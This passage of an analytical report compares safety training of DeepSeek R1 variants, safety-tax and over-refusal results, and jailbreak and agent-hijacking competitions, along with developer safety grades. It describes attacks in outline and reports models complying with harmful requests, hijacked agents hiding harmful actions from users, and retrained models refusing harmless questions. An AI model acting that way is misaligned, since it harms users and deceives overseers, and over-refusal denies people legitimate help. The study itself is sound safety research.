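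DeepSeek's distillation may still have weakened the safety of these models, as *Safety Tax* and other studies suggest. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a Huawei study of 32 models, also concludes that distillation and other later training may systematically weaken safety. China Unicom found a much smaller effect in Chinese-language tests. Distillation lowered average accuracy at recognising risky content from 76.2% to 74.0%, but the share of harmful answers also fell, from 5.6% to 3.1%.

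As a partial test of whether any extra training improves safety, Wang and colleagues retrained the 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples from another safety dataset, *SafeChain*. Its safety score rose from 45.4 to 67.1, compared with 93.3 for the same number of STAR-1 examples. Using 40,000 SafeChain examples raised it only to 70.6. The content of the examples mattered far more than their number, so counting safety examples is a poor way to measure developer effort.

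The STAR-1 team selected its 1,000 examples from about 530,000 harmful requests. It removed duplicates to leave 41,000, then had R1 write a reasoned answer to each under a written safety policy. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the team kept fewer than 3% of the 41,000. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on these examples took only 45 minutes on eight graphics processors, whereas Huawei used 1,000 of its Ascend chips to retrain the full R1.

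Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, who made RealSafe-R1, also used R1 to write their safety examples. They had noticed that R1 often mentioned the risks of a request while reasoning and then complied anyway. When they told it to refuse requests with clear risks, it produced enough good refusals to train the smaller models. R1 could already do much of the reasoning that safe behaviour required, which helped the researchers improve safety but had not made R1 safe by itself.

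By the end of April 2025, about three months after R1's release, four of these projects had reported safer versions. DeepSeek could probably have achieved some of the same gains before release. But the outside teams started with a finished model and published reports of its weaknesses, and their experiments do not measure how much safety work DeepSeek did.

### How well the gains hold up under attack

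Zhang, Zeng and colleagues tested RealSafe-R1 with PAIR, an automated attack that adapts to the model's answers. The next table gives harm scores from 0 to 1, where lower is safer. The last two columns show how often the models fully answered safe questions that resemble harmful ones.

| Parameters (billions) | Direct harm, before | PAIR harm, before | PAIR harm, after | Safe questions answered, before | Safe questions answered, after |
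|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 78.4% | 18.4% |
| 7 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 90.0% | 9.6% |
| 8 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 90.8% | 56.8% |
| 14 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 94.0% | 74.8% |
| 32 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 94.0% | 79.2% |

After retraining, the direct harm score was 0.00 at every size. Scores under PAIR, an attack that adapts to the model's replies, also fell a great deal, but the 32-billion-parameter model still scored 0.27, about as high as its original score on direct requests. That model's score under a second attack, based on persuasion, fell from 0.61 to 0.10. Much of the protection therefore held under attack, though less of it against PAIR.

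The two smallest models had low PAIR scores, but they also refused most of the safe questions, so they probably resisted attacks partly by refusing almost anything that looked dangerous. The evidence of robustness is stronger for the 14-billion-parameter model, which had a PAIR score of 0.15 and answered three-quarters of the safe questions.

Before retraining, the larger distilled models were safer on direct requests but more vulnerable to PAIR. This is some of the clearest evidence that capability can have opposing effects on safety. But the five models come from two families, and a small model may seem less vulnerable to PAIR simply because it gives poor answers.

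STAR-1 also raised the 32-billion-parameter model's share of safe answers on WildJailbreak, a fixed collection of adversarial prompts, from 58.4% to 93.6%. A fixed collection is an easier test than an attack that adapts, so this result does not show that STAR-1 is more robust than RealSafe-R1.

The evidence for the full R1 is weaker. The protection in Huawei's version fell from nearly 100% to 40% when testers disguised their requests. China Unicom did not test jailbreaks, and Microsoft warns in the *MAI-DS-R1* model card that the model may still be vulnerable to adversarial prompts. None of the six projects reports a test against human experts who had time to develop attacks for the new model.

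Anyone who downloads a safer version of R1 can also retrain it to undo the safety gains. Murphy and colleagues found R1's refusals easy to remove, and Perplexity removed the model's political restrictions by retraining it on about 40,000 examples.

### Does safety training cost capability?

If safety training badly damaged reasoning, a developer competing on benchmarks would have a reason to do little of it. Researchers call such a loss a safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it by comparing a model's reasoning performance J before and after safety training:

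T = J(θ₀) − J(θ)

Here θ₀ is the original weights and θ is the weights after safety training. A tax exists only if T is positive. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines the tax as something safety training "will inevitably" cause. That definition assumes T is always positive, but STAR-1's largest model is a counterexample on the benchmarks its makers used.

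The strongest evidence that safety training reduces reasoning ability comes from *Safety Tax*. Huang and colleagues started with s1.1, a reasoning model built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, and trained it on one of two sets of 1,000 safety examples. The SafeChain examples contained long reasoning, while the DirectRefusal examples contained a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal.

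| Version | Harmful answers | Average reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1) | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| s1.1 after SafeChain | 30.8% | 56.3% |
| s1.1 after DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 32.5% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered reasoning accuracy by 30.9 points, leaving the model worse at reasoning than before it had any reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7.1 points and left many harmful answers. On another model, LIMO, SafeChain lowered accuracy on GPQA by 8 points, and harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

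These results look very different from STAR-1's, even though both studies trained the same 32-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 on 1,000 examples for five epochs. On GPQA, the model's accuracy fell by 15.2 points with DirectRefusal and 1.0 with SafeChain, but rose by 5.0 with STAR-1. GPQA has only 198 questions, so the STAR-1 gain is about ten questions and could be due to chance. The DirectRefusal loss is about 30 questions and is less likely to be due to chance.

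The style of the examples probably explains much of the difference. DirectRefusal teaches a model to stop thinking almost immediately, and this may carry over to mathematics and science. STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 used long reasoning generated by R1, which is closer to how the distilled models already worked. After seeing how little SafeChain harmed the distilled R1, Huang and colleagues suggested that such familiar data might do less damage.

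Huang and colleagues also used a learning rate five times as high as STAR-1's. The learning rate controls how strongly each training step changes the weights, so the higher rate could have increased the damage. It cannot explain why DirectRefusal did more harm than SafeChain, since both used the same rate.

Even in the more favourable studies, safety training seems to have reduced capability slightly. RealSafe-R1's average capability score rose at four of its five sizes, but that average includes TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Without it, four of the five models lost between 0.8 and 1.9 points, and only the 14-billion-parameter model improved. Coding scores fell most consistently, dropping in all five RealSafe-R1 models, all seven of China Unicom's and four of the five STAR-1 models, usually by a few points. China Unicom's coding scores fell even though it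 had mixed general reasoning examples into its safety data to prevent such losses.

In 2026, researchers were still trying to remove what remained of the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes earlier attempts, including one that froze the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. *SAVeR²* proposes first teaching the model to reason about safety, then selecting examples of moderate difficulty, and finally using reinforcement learning with rewards that software can check.

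Losing one or two points is a weak excuse for leaving a model open to plain harmful requests. A developer that tried something like DirectRefusal and saw reasoning accuracy halve might well have concluded that safety requires a large loss of capability. It would have needed better training data to make the model safer without that loss.

### The cost in refused questions

Capability benchmarks do not measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because nothing in a mathematics problem looks dangerous. The 7-billion-parameter version of RealSafe-R1 kept its average capability score and scored perfectly on direct harmful requests, but it fully answered only 9.6% of the safe questions in the over-refusal test, down from 90%. In one example, the 32-billion-parameter version refused to discuss how to carry out a risky plan, although the question mentioned nothing harmful.

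Zhang, Zeng and colleagues call the increase in refusals slight, which is hard to reconcile with losses of 15 to 80 percentage points. They suggest refusals increased because their training data contained no harmless requests. The 32-billion-parameter model refused too many harmless requests, yet it still fully complied with 31.8% of harmful prompts taken from real conversations.

In STAR-1, Wang and colleagues tried to fix the same problem by adding up to 915 innocent requests, with helpful answers, to the training data. GPT-4o produced these requests by rewriting similar harmful ones. Across two models, the share of borderline safe questions that the models did not refuse rose from 68.9% to 78.1%. The reasoning score rose from 56.3% to 57.2%, but the safety score fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

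## Safety scores, capability and developer effort across many models

The retraining experiments on R1 showed that safety work can raise a model's safety scores with little change in capability. But they don't show how much of the variation in safety scores among released models comes from such work. Studies of many models give a better idea, although most measure only capability and safety, not developer effort.

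### Safetywashing

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything apart from capability. They use the term for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. If a benchmark score rises whenever models become more capable, a company can report safety progress without doing any safety work.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score. They put the models' results on 12 capability benchmarks into a matrix B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A standard technique called principal component analysis then found PC₁, the weighting of the benchmarks along which the models differed most. The capability score of model i is

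Cᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the models' benchmark results. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety measure, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed (the Spearman correlation). A result of 100% means the rankings are in the same order, and −100% means they are in reverse order. They flipped some of the measures so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

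| Safety measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising moral considerations) | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench (answers that people prefer) | 78.7% |
| Resistance to GCG, an automated jailbreak | −28.4% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Resistance to TAP, another automated jailbreak | −42.8% |
| Not flattering the user | −66.8% |
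| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Whether safety scores follow capability depends heavily on which safety benchmark is used. About half the benchmarks in the study were closely tied to capability, but jailbreak resistance was not. More capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak. If all 26 models took each test, a correlation must be at least about 39% in either direction to be statistically significant. Among the jailbreak results, only the one for TAP reaches that threshold, and it does so narrowly.

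The study didn't measure developer effort, so a negative correlation doesn't show that capability weakened the models' defences. Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B had one of the highest capability scores (4.85) and Meta's Llama 2 7B had a much lower one (−1.86), yet HarmBench had found Llama 2 models unusually hard to attack. If Meta did more refusal training than Mistral, this confounding difference could produce a negative correlation even if capability had no effect.

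### Two public competitions

The models in *Safetywashing* are now far behind the frontier, and the study used attacks prepared in advance. In 2025 the security company Gray Swan AI ran competitions in which people attacked newer models for cash prizes.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that Gray Swan ran with UK AISI in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people tried to make agents based on 22 models break their rules, for example by leaking private data or making forbidden purchases. About 62,000 of their 1.8 million attempts succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most robust. The organisers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them on 19 models. With one attempt per rule, the attacks broke 20% to 60% of the rules, depending on the model. Within 10 to 100 attempts, they broke nearly all of the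 rules on most models.

More capable models were somewhat harder to attack, but there were clear exceptions. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was much more capable than its GPT-4o but not correspondingly more robust. Attacks succeeded at very different rates against two other OpenAI models, o3-mini and o4-mini, even though they had similar capability. A single company-wide level of effort can't explain that difference any better than capability can, because OpenAI made both models.

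The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models' robustness to attacks from this competition with their scores on the science benchmark GPQA, used as a measure of capability. It reports an R² of 0.097, so a straight line based on capability accounts for about 10% of the variation in robustness. The correlation is about 0.31.

Later in 2025, Gray Swan held a competition to hijack 13 models, and CAISI helped analyse the results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counted an attack as successful only if the agent did the harmful task and, in most scenarios, also hid this from the user in its final message. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37.

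The correlation between GPQA scores and attack success was −0.31, so more capable models were again slightly more robust. The squared correlation, 0.096, was almost the same as in the earlier competition. With only 13 models, the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.3), but the results of two competitions with mostly different models suggest that capability, or something that comes with it, slightly improves robustness.

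A larger benefit is also possible. The usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.31 across 13 models runs from about −0.3 to 0.7, and even that is probably too narrow, because the models came from only nine developers and models from one company tend to resemble each other. The range of capability matters too. If U stands for everything else that affects robustness, and U is unrelated to capability, then

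R² = b²Var(C) / (b²Var(C) + Var(U))

Frontier models score within a fairly narrow range on GPQA, which keeps Var(C) small. Doubling the spread of capability would multiply Var(C) by four and raise R² from 0.097 to about 0.30, with no change in b, the effect of each extra point of capability. So these studies show that capability is a poor predictor of which frontier model is safer, but they provide less evidence about how a frontier model compares with a much weaker one.

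### How much depends on the developer

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Attacks succeeded less often against the Claude and GPT-5 models than against the other families. This is reasonable evidence, but it comes from comparisons like these, not from a statistical model that includes the developer as a variable.

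Among Anthropic's models, the more capable ones were more robust. The attack success rate was 1.3% for Haiku 4.5 (the smallest model), 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Comparing models from one company removes many of the differences between developers, so capability may have helped. But Anthropic could also have given Opus more safety training, and the organisers ran Haiku with reasoning on and the other two with it off.

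A developer's results can also change quickly. When the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The test may account for part of that improvement, because people had developed some of the attacks against the older model and none against the newer one. Gray Swan has kept running the competition, with rounds up to August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so later data could show whether such improvements hold against new attacks.

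The UK AI Security Institute gives developers more credit than the competition papers do. It attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and resources that go into developing, testing and deploying them. Its staff have tested more than 30 systems since November 2023 and found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system whose safeguards they tested. The time an expert needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two leading systems released six months apart.

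In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) of the UK team reports that the team needed between about 30 minutes and about 5 hours to jailbreak the latest models from different providers. The gap was wider within a single model, which took about 5 hours to jailbreak for requests about biological weapons and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

Davies calls expert time a rough measure, and it depends on what the attackers already know. For instance, the 10-minute jailbreak used a public attack. The team also doesn't name the models in these comparisons or say what their developers spent, so outsiders can't check whether spending and attack times rise together. A low R² for capability doesn't show that they do, because the other 90% of the variation includes the effects of model design, open weights and luck as well as effort.

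Still, UK AISI is better placed than most testers to judge the cause, because it has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on finding and fixing attacks and has seen some of their effort firsthand. The difference between kinds of harm within one model is also strong evidence that effort matters. The model's general capability is the same for every kind of harm, but developers had added filters and training aimed specifically at biological weapons.

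### Looking for effort outside the scores

The most direct measures of effort would be the money, staff and computing power each developer devotes to safeguards, but hardly any of this is public. The company survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes nine questions about safety practices, frameworks and teams, but only five of the nine companies replied. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which received the four lowest grades, did not reply, so the information is missing for the companies where it would be most useful.

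Published safety frameworks, which describe the dangers a company looks for and what it will do if it finds them, are easier to compare. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published one, and the other four companies have not. But these frameworks are stated commitments, which the Future of Life Institute itself calls "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier pledges to pause development at certain danger thresholds. In the same month, FAR.AI found no reliable jailbreaks for Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models, so a company can evidently strengthen its filters even as it weakens its framework.

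Testing before release is a closer measure of the work developers actually do. System cards often describe these tests, and the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did far more of them than the other companies. But much of this testing measures whether a model *could* help build a weapon, not whether it refuses. Timing also matters. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished testing its model only after it had been used broadly inside the company for a period.

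How quickly a company fixes problems after release could be a better measure, because it shows what the company does once it knows about them. xAI added some filters within a week of Grok 4's launch, while DeepSeek released V4 Pro vulnerable to a jailbreak that people had already shared for an earlier model. A record of when each company learned of an attack and when it fixed the weakness would allow a fair comparison. UK AISI must have some of these dates from its work with developers, but Davies does not give them.

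Public information is also becoming scarcer. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose about their models. Fudan University, summarising Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports that the average transparency score fell from 58 to 40. Changes in the companies or questions covered could explain some of the fall. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found more organisations adopting responsible AI policies, so companies may be publishing more principles while revealing less about what they do.

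### Grades beside test results

The AI Safety Index is the broadest comparison of developers' safety practices. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. The overall score is the average of the six area scores on the American grade scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

Overall grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* include safety test results, so comparing the two would be partly circular. The problem was worse in the 2025 edition, which used Cisco's jailbreak results and Gray Swan's first competition as indicators. The July 2026 edition dropped both but added a set of tests that includes attacks on agents. All the tests fall under the current harms category, so the grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks are a more independent measure of developer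 effort.

The next table compares these grades with results from three of the tests in the 2026 edition. Lower scores are safer for agent attacks, while higher scores are safer on HarmBench and AIR-Bench. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that break laws or company policies.

| Developer | Overall, 2025 | Overall, 2026 | Risk assessment, 2026 | Frameworks, 2026 | Agent attacks | HarmBench | AIR-Bench |
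|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | B- | 44.5 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | 41.5 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C+ | C | 68.0 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | C- | – | – | – |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | F | D- | 75.8 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Alibaba | – | 0.87 | F | D- | – | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | D- | D | 90.1 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
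| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | F | 90.9 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F | F | 90.9 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The seven companies with an agent score rank in nearly the same order on resistance to agent attacks as on their average grade for risk assessment and frameworks (rank correlation 0.92). Only two neighbouring pairs swap places, Anthropic with OpenAI and xAI with Z.ai.

The correlation is weaker on HarmBench (0.70) and weaker still on AIR-Bench (about 0.3). Alibaba has an F for risk assessment and no published framework, yet it ties with OpenAI for the best HarmBench score. Z.ai has the best AIR-Bench score, perhaps because its model refuses too much. The model scored only 0.46 on XSTest, which penalises refusals of harmless requests. Google's AIR-Bench score of 0.77 is probably an error, because its scores on the four parts of the test range from 0.81 to 0.85. Using 0.83 instead raises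 the correlation to about 0.4.

This pattern makes some sense if plain refusals take little effort to achieve, as seems to have been the case for Grok 4, while resistance to attack takes continued testing and repair. The grades for frameworks and risk assessment come closer to measuring that kind of work. But seven agent scores from one table aren't enough to establish this explanation.

Results from the competitions match the grades less closely. Google came third in the 2025 index, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest of the 13 models to hijack. xAI ranked below Google, but when Dziemian and colleagues replayed the successful attacks, Grok 4 was in the most robust group with the Claude and GPT models.

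Meta has no results in the 2026 tests, so its rise to fourth place can't be checked against them. In January 2025, Cisco's attack worked about equally well on Meta's and DeepSeek's models, but that year's index placed Meta well above DeepSeek, so its grades reflected a difference between the companies that the attack results did not show.

### Objections to the index

The index rewards disclosure, because ten of its 37 indicators concern sharing information and the other areas rely largely on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. DeepSeek's 2025 grade, for example, doesn't reflect the company's account of R1's safety training, which it published only after the reviewers had finished.

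Some of the norms behind the grades are also less common in China. The 2025 edition calls its method "rather Western-centric" because it gives weight to self-regulation and openness, while Chinese companies already face binding rules. The 2026 edition gave reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation for each area. It attributes the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba largely to those rules rather than to leadership by the companies, so the Chinese setting can raise a grade as well as lower it. An American and a French company received failing grades along with DeepSeek, so nationality does not explain the bottom of the table.

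Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can add whatever safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). One indicator does grade companies on whether they prevent people from removing safeguards through retraining, and preventing this is nearly impossible once the weights are public. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral release the weights of their best models, and all three are in the lower half of the ranking. Open weights could therefore lower a company's grade and its models' resistance to attack even if it does as much safety work as other companies.

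Axios also notes that several of the reviewers are known for their serious concerns about advanced AI. Those concerns probably affect how harsh the grades are more than how the companies rank, because a reviewer who gives nearly every company an F on preparing for extreme risks still has to compare them on testing and frameworks.

Much of the index covers topics that have little to do with refusals, such as whistleblower protection and military contracts. xAI's failing grade for current harms is largely due to reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of real people, including minors. That is a serious failure, but it doesn't contradict the company's good score on HarmBench, which tests text.

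The hardest objection to answer is that rich developers can afford both capability and safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the highest grades, the best agent scores and the most capable models in the group. The correlation of 0.92 between grades and resistance could therefore come from effort, capability or money.

Including capability, effort, money and open weights in one equation would not solve the problem of having so few developers. The equation would have five unknowns, a baseline and one effect for each factor, and only seven agent scores to estimate them from. Testing 50 models from the same companies would make each company's score more precise but would add almost no variation in effort between companies.

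Cases where capability and developer effort don't rise together are more useful. xAI has trained highly capable models but has low grades for its safety practices, and its agent score is close to DeepSeek's. This supports effort over capability as the explanation for safety scores. Z.ai and DeepSeek had models of similar general capability, but Z.ai has a slightly higher grade and its model was more resistant in CAISI's tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro counts against both explanations, since it was very capable and came from a company with one of the better grades.

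### Effort, competence and priorities

Even a perfect record of hours and spending would leave some results unexplained, because developers differ in how well they use their effort and in what they use it for. Let E be a developer's total safety effort, pₖ the share that goes to one kind of harm k, and q what each unit of effort achieves. The safety score for that harm is then

Sₖ = a + bC + q·pₖ·E

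A test can measure at most the product q·pₖ·E. Suppose safety work has added 40 points to a model's score for cyberattacks. The developer may have put in 100 units of effort, with 40% of it on cyberattacks and each of those units adding one point. The same gain would come from 50 units with 80% on cyberattacks, or from 100 units with 80% on cyberattacks and half the skill, so that each of those units adds half a point.

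Competence at safety training can vary widely. With the same number of training examples, STAR-1 improved a distilled version of R1 far more than SafeChain did. Meta's entry in the later Gray Swan competition, SecAlign-70B, was a version of Llama trained specifically to resist planted instructions. Dziemian and colleagues nevertheless place it among the open-weight models, which were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT families. A low score for SecAlign-70B can hardly be explained by a lack of effort.

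Developers' priorities are easier to see, because testers can compare kinds of harm within one model. The 2026 index includes a test of how often models answer hazardous expert questions about viruses. xAI's Grok 4.3 answered 43.9% of them, about the same as Anthropic's Opus 4.7 (42.3%) and far fewer than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (84.0%) or DeepSeek V4 Pro (100%). xAI has a failing grade overall, but had said it was concentrating its filters on biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI may allow more of these questions on purpose, since legitimate researchers ask them too.

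If q is the same for two kinds of harm, dividing one gain by the other cancels q and E and leaves the ratio of the two harms' shares. In practice, some harms are easier to defend against. UK AISI notes that filters can block a subject more safely when it has few innocent uses, which helps with biological weapons but makes hacking much harder to defend against. Its team needed 5 hours to get past one model's safeguards for biological requests and 10 minutes for other requests, but that gap probably exaggerates how much more the developer cared about biology.
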